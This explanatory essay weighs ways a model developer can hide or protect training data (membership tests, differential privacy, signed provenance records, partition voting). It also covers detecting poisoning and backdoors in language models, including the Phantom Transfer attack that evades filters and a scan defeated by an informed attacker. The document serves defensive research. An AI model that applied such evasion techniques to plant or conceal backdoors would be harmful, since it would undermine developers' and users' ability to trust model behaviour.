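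Better tests may recover some of what rewriting hides. Yin and colleagues applied their reconstruction method to models fine-tuned on paraphrased competition maths problems. On one set, the AUC was 0.862, compared with 0.859 for the original wording, but the training problems dated from 2021 to 2024 and the rest from 2025, so the method may partly have detected the year. A second set, which the team split at random, gives more convincing evidence. Paraphrasing lowered the method's AUC only from 0.705 to 0.685 on that set, while the AUC of an older test that relies on a comparison model fell from 0.703 to 0.601. This suggests that paraphrasing hides training data less well from someone who has the weights.

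### Synthetic data and planted confusion

A developer can also train on model-generated text. This makes the original web pages harder to trace, but it can reveal which model wrote the text. Yin's team trained a small Qwen model only on worked solutions by either DeepSeek-R1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tested whether its answers were more similar to those solutions than to the other model's solutions to the same questions. Using only sampled text, the test had an AUC of 0.904 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.808 for Gemini. Mixing in other data, as a commercial developer would, should make the source model harder to identify.

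The original pages may also leave a faint trace in the synthetic text. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted records in a generator's training data and looked for signs of them in its output. Typically, none of a record's four-token sequences appeared there, but a simple model of token pairs could detect small shifts in which tokens tended to occur together. The tester needs to see the synthetic text, so this threatens a developer who publishes a synthetic dataset more than one who keeps it private.

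A developer could also try to make membership tests give wrong answers by altering its training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) did this for chosen texts in *What Really is a Member?*, and pushed the tests' performance well below random guessing. They also prove that a test's accuracy trades off against its resistance to this kind of tampering. No published evidence shows a developer doing this to mislead investigators, but the possibility weakens any negative result when the developer has a reason to hide its data.

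### Differential privacy

Most of these measures work until somebody invents a better test. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit that holds for every test, including future ones. During training, the developer caps how much any one document can change the model and adds random noise to cover what remains. The guarantee has two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Whatever test an outsider uses:

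share of used documents caught ≤ e^ε × share of unused documents flagged + δ

With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused documents can catch at most about 2.7 per cent of the used ones. With ε = 8, the formula sets no limit below 100 per cent at that error rate.

Differential privacy is poorly suited to hiding a whole source because its guarantee normally covers one document. For a group of documents, ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. A strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 per document becomes ε = 10 for a website with 100 pages, which offers almost no protection. The developer could treat each website as a single unit, but would then need to add enough noise to mask the effect of the largest one. The noise needed to hide Wikipedia's influence would make the model useless.

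The noise also makes models worse. Ippolito and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this was why no leading large language model used the technique. In 2026 Ertan and colleagues still described a noticeable loss of quality, difficult tuning and trouble with large models.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it hides | What still shows | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing less | Sources that papers would name | Legal filings, court evidence, old papers | Very little |
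| Code names and confidentiality agreements | Customers and instructions | Whatever one worker or open folder gives away | Legal work |
| Using intermediaries | The developer's name in site logs | Markers in the text | Fees, less control, legal risk |
| Separate or borrowed tokenizer | The mixture of training text | Embeddings, if the weights are public | More tokens per text |
| Withholding weights | Embeddings and changes from fine-tuning | The text the model writes | No open release |
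| Withholding probabilities | The loss on each text | Sampled continuations | A feature some customers want |
| Blocking verbatim output | Exact recitation | Close copies, odd detours | A lookup for every token |
| Removing duplicates | Repeated texts and traps | Faint traces of single copies | Close to zero |
| Rewriting with a model | The original wording | Facts, and sometimes the rewriting model | Computing, some lost benefit |
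| Differential privacy | Single documents | Large sources | A worse model |
| Secret filters and collection dates | What gets in, and when | Clues from older models and site logs | Very little |

### Hiding a source or hiding the details

That table involves two secrets. The first is that Wren's developer uses a source, and the second is how it uses the source, including the version, the weight in the mixture, the filters and the date of collection.

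A developer cannot hide its use of a source that nearly every developer uses. If an attacker already believes that nine in ten developers train on Common Crawl, the attacker will assume that Wren's developer probably does too, even if that developer says nothing and has a perfect defence against membership tests.

Secrecy can work for a small and unusual source. If a developer takes text from 20 of 1,000 similar hobby forums, an attacker who doesn't know which 20 will waste 49 of every 50 posts on the others. But the owners of those 20 forums may notice the crawler, so the developer would have to collect the text through somebody else.

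Details are easier to keep secret because fewer people need to know them and outsiders have no good way to measure them. To find out whether Wren's filters accept a certain style of page, an outsider could publish marked pages in several styles and wait for the next model. This test takes months, produces one round of results per release, and relies on traces of single documents, which are the weakest kind of evidence.

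A developer can disclose much of its training data and still withhold details of how it was used. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, names the public datasets from Nvidia's Nemotron collection that supplied about 70 per cent of the model's 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens. It includes version numbers and gives March 2026 as the latest collection date. An attacker could download and study those datasets. But the list isn't exhaustive, so the remaining tokens, roughly 3.75 trillion, may include unnamed sources. The mixture also changed during training, from 19 datasets at the start to 57 later, with shifting weights. Someone who had planted text in one of the named datasets would therefore struggle to work out how often the model saw it, or whether it came early or late in training.

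Hiding the collection date protects Wikipedia data well, because editors soon undo most bad edits, but it does little against someone who owns a website and can leave a poisoned page up for two years. Hiding the filters helps in both cases, although an attacker can practise on the published filters of projects such as Olmo 3 and hope that Wren's are similar.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can easily change a key after losing it. Security engineers have since applied the principle to many systems besides ciphers, usually to warn against designs that are safe only while nobody understands them.

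Wren's list of sources looks much more like a cipher's design than its key. Many people know the list, it changes slowly, and the developer can't replace it after a leak because sources such as Wikipedia have no equivalent. A randomly chosen collection date is closer to a key, because the developer can draw a new one for each release and tell very few people. Following Kerckhoffs, the developer should assume that attackers have the list and ask whether Wren would still be safe.

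The usual reply is that imperfect secrecy is still useful. MITRE recommends query limits for the same reason, saying they can increase the time and cost of an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker who had to guess the sources needed to publish 500 times as many documents as a well-informed one and ran a much greater risk of discovery, which could be enough to stop someone working alone.

A factor of 500 is small by cryptographic standards. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, so 500 is equivalent to about nine bits, while modern ciphers commonly use at least 128. An organisation that already publishes millions of articles can manage an increase of that size. But cryptographers can publish their designs because their ciphers are extremely strong even when the design is known, and no known method of cleaning web data comes close. Until one does, keeping filters and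 dates secret seems worth the small effort, provided that the developer doesn't rely on it.

### Poison that is already there

Hiding a source doesn't change the text in it, so every poisoned page in Common Crawl would still be there if Wren's developer stopped naming the archive. MITRE treats cleaning the training data as a separate measure from limiting what a company publishes.

A few of the methods in the table do affect poisoning, because they change the data or the training. Deduplication removes identical copies of a planted page. Rewriting destroys gibberish triggers, but Graf's team found that it leaves most false claims intact. Differential privacy limits how much a handful of documents can change a model, but with ε = 0.1 for one document, the guarantee for 250 documents is ε = 25, which is far too weak to be meaningful. A filter on verbatim output does not protect against a backdoor,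 which can change a model's behavior without making it reproduce any training document.

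## What does secrecy cost, and what protects sources that are already known?

Hiding the pages Wren learned from also prevents outsiders from noticing and reporting poisoned ones. They also can't check directly whether Wren trained on the questions in a test it does well on. Anyone can search Olmo 3's published data for a benchmark's questions, but with a closed model outsiders have to use statistical tests, which were right only 60 per cent of the time in Zarzecki's audit.

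### How outsiders got LAION-5B repaired

Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the list included links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of them confirmed.

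LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contain only links and that it had developed its own filters for them, but it still took the datasets offline. In August 2024 it released a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it made the repair with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, using lists of known links and image hashes. The repair removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is about one in 2.6 million, so someone browsing the dataset would have been unlikely to find them.

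The repair took eight months and covered only material that somebody had already identified. It couldn't change the copies of the old list that people had downloaded, or the models they had trained. But it happened because strangers could read the list, and an attacker looking for expired domains relies on the same openness.

### When only the developer can look

Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images and videos in data it had gathered for its AI models. Amazon removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Child safety officials complained that Amazon hadn't said where the material came from, which could stop the police from finding perpetrators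 and protecting victims.

Three months later, Amazon (2026) said in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items its scan flagged in 2025. The other 99.6 per cent were false alarms. By then Amazon had given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed items. The problem was far smaller than the first reports suggested, but the public could not learn this until Amazon checked its own data.

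The case also shows that a developer can help trace harm without publishing its sources, because Amazon sent the addresses only to the organisation that could act on them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) blamed the wider problem on developers "not having or sharing" clear records. A developer can answer a regulator's question in private without publishing its records, but only if it kept them.

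Developers' usual reasons for secrecy are competition, copyright claims, the fear of helping attackers, and confidentiality. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ) and its partners abroad, companies often keep training data in one place, which attracts thieves because much of the data is personal or sensitive. An attacker may also extract some of it from the finished model. These risks are a strong reason to keep a hospital's records private, but a weaker reason to refuse to say that a model was trained on medical records. None of the reasons for secrecy seems strong enough to justify keeping out an auditor who is bound to confidentiality.

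### Signed records

Some protections work even if an attacker knows every source. The simplest is a reliable record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The main government advice on this is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the American civilian cyber security agency, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They recommend a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite. For Wren, it might work like this:

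1. When a file arrives, the developer records its source, the date and its hash, and signs the record.
2. If an engineer later crops a picture or corrects a label, the new version gets its own record, signed by that engineer. The old record stays.
3. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, a common way to make such a database tamper-evident. Changing an old record would break the chain.
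4. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing everything.

This makes it hard for an intruder or a dishonest employee to alter the data unnoticed after collection. It also speeds up the cleaning, because when researchers identify a propaganda site, Wren's developer can look up every document it took from the site and every model trained on them.

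Even a complete record or a valid signature can't show that the source was honest, so the developer still has to check the data. According to the change list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a March 2026 revision of the guide from NCSC-NZ and its partners added advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to test whether models behave as expected.

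For web crawls, the NSA and its partners repeat Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to rely on agreement between many websites. They also advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Few chatbot developers could follow that advice, but it is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and government departments.

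Some of the agencies' advice now looks doubtful. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but judging by the later results from Souly and colleagues, this does little against a simple backdoor. They also say that sudden changes in a model's performance are a sign of an attack, while slow ones are a sign that the world has changed since the training data was collected. But a backdoor causes neither kind of change until somebody uses the trigger.

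In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a common format for such records, a "software bill of materials" for AI, which lists a system's components and which its author signs. Each dataset's entry gives its hash, its origin, how it was collected, processed and labelled, and whether it derives largely from another dataset. That last field would have helped trace the leaked keys that Truffle Security followed from The Stack into smaller collections. The format is voluntary, and the group says the list won't protect anyone unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

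### Letting many models vote

Records can't stop a poisoned page that nobody has recognised. Partition aggregation limits how much harm such a page can do, with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* groups, based only on the example itself.
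2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. To classify a new item, all *k* classifiers vote, and the most popular answer wins.

A planted example lands in one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers decide whether a message is spam, and 32 say yes and 18 say no. An attacker who controls one of the 32 can switch its vote, which narrows the gap by two. After six switches the result is 26 to 24, and "yes" still wins. A seventh makes it 25 each. The method settles ties by a fixed order of the answers, so "yes" might then lose. In general, if the winner has *n₁* votes and the runner-up *n₂*, the result is safe against *r* corrupted groups whenever:

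n₁ − n₂ > 2r

The guarantee holds regardless of what the poison looks like or how much of it is in a group. An attacker who puts a million bad examples into one group still controls only one vote. The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows the hash function, the data and every classifier, much as Kerckhoffs said a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't affect a classifier trained without poison.

 

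Editing an existing example can count double, because the edited version may land in a different group from the original.

This gives more protection when each classifier needs less data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs, the same guarantee covered only nine. Photographs take more examples to learn than digits, so they had to stay in fewer, larger groups. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each example in several overlapping groups. Further gains may be small. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more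 than roughly *N/n* poisoned ones in a training set of *N*. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit.

Language models need an enormous amount of data, which makes *N/n* small. To guarantee an answer against 250 planted documents, Wren's developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among them would give each about 12 billion. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 590 million parameters, slightly smaller than the smallest that Souly's team trained. Training all 501 needn't take more compute than training one large model, since the total amount of text is the same. But every answer would require running all 501 models, about 295 billion parameters in total, and would only be as good as a very small chatbot's.

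The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one document can capture a whole model. If each model took about 250 documents to corrupt, an attacker would need some 63,000 to capture 251 of the 501 models. That would be a useful obstacle, but it has not been proven.

Majority voting is also harder with chatbots than with classifiers, because fifty chatbots asked for a poem will write fifty different poems, leaving no majority to follow. They could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would have to hold at every token, because changing the result of one close vote could change the rest of the answer. The method looks more practical for the small classifiers inside a developer's pipeline, such as the one that scores web pages for quality. Grouping that classifier's training examples by website would also limit each site's influence to one vote, however many pages its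 owner published.

### Filtering out poisoned text

Developers already filter their data for quality and can check it for poisoning at the same time. The NSA and its partners call this "a best-effort endeavor" at web scale and don't prescribe a method.

Even an imperfect filter can help. Suppose one catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly discards 1 per cent of clean ones. Applied to the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix, it would throw away about 31 million good pages, which the developer would hardly miss. An attacker whose 250 documents had reached the filter would have 25 left, and would need ten times as many to get 250 through. False alarms make little work here because the developer only has to delete a page. They make far more when somebody has to investigate each one. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so its scan wrongly flagged only a tiny share of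 them, yet it still sent NCMEC about 250 false reports for every true one.

But 90 per cent is realistic only for crude poison. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several text scanners on prompts containing backdoor triggers for models that handle both text and images. A gibberish detector flagged 70 per cent of the prompts in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters, but the scanners caught almost none of the prompts in which the trigger was an inserted word.

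Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, went further and made poison with no trigger or suspicious statement. They told Google's Gemma 3 to love a certain subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to thousands of everyday requests. Then they deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model rated as favourable to it. The remaining answers look innocent, such as one that defines an API as a software intermediary. The team fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom after various filters had cleaned the data. Models trained on unpoisoned answers almost never named it.

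| Defence | Poisoned examples caught | GPT-4.1 named the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tenth of the data at random | – | 50% |
| Looking for unusual word frequencies | 5.1% | 54% |
| A model looking for suspicious themes | 1.2% | 58% |
| A model told exactly how the attack works | 5.8% | 56% |
| Rewriting every answer | – | 44% |

The word-frequency check and the model looking for themes each caught every example of a cruder attack that used the trigger "BadMagick". On the new poison, they flagged about as many examples as they did on clean data, so they were little better than chance. Rewriting helped more in some other tests. With Ronald Reagan as the subject, it cut the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's rate from 78 to 24 per cent.

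Draganov and colleagues don't know exactly how the preference gets through. They suggest models learn during pre-training to associate certain turns of phrase with certain subjects. Their main datasets were 100 per cent poisoned, so a developer would have to fine-tune on a collection made by the attacker. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so mixing in clean data should weaken this attack. The examples looked harmless to the team, but they didn't test whether human readers would notice anything.

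### Finding a backdoor after training

If poison gets past the filters, the developer can still examine the finished model, usually without knowing whether there is a trigger to find.

Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses this to find backdoors. It gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to each (The Hacker News, 2026). In tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 that had backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time. The scanner also needs the model's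 weights, so Wren's developer could run it, but customers and independent researchers couldn't unless the developer gave them access.

The scanner may struggle when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers didn't run the whole scanner, but they tested its first step by letting the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts related to the backdoor.

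For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test methods for finding backdoors. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found one, and instead kept finding general-purpose strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

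Trying candidate triggers worked much better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A defender could try every single token in a vocabulary by generating several million answers. Trying every phrase would be far harder, since even 24,000 tokens form about 14 trillion three-token phrases. No method found every backdoor, though Hughes and colleagues noticed that many poisoned models were unusually easy to trick in other ways, which could prompt a closer look.

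Questioning the model is even less reliable. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models about their preferences, and another model judged that something was wrong in every case, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model. When they made the preference depend on a trigger, the same questions were much less effective.

A developer could instead watch for a backdoor activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, without knowing the trigger, predicted imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Researchers had planted those backdoors, and one planted by an attacker might produce different internal activity.

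The most recent method, from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token from the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top-scoring token belonged to the trigger. Khilar then tested the scan against an attacker who knew how it worked, froze some of the model's layers during training and filled them with noise. The scan found none of those 16 triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time in the eight models filled with noise. In another eight, the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the model, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it.
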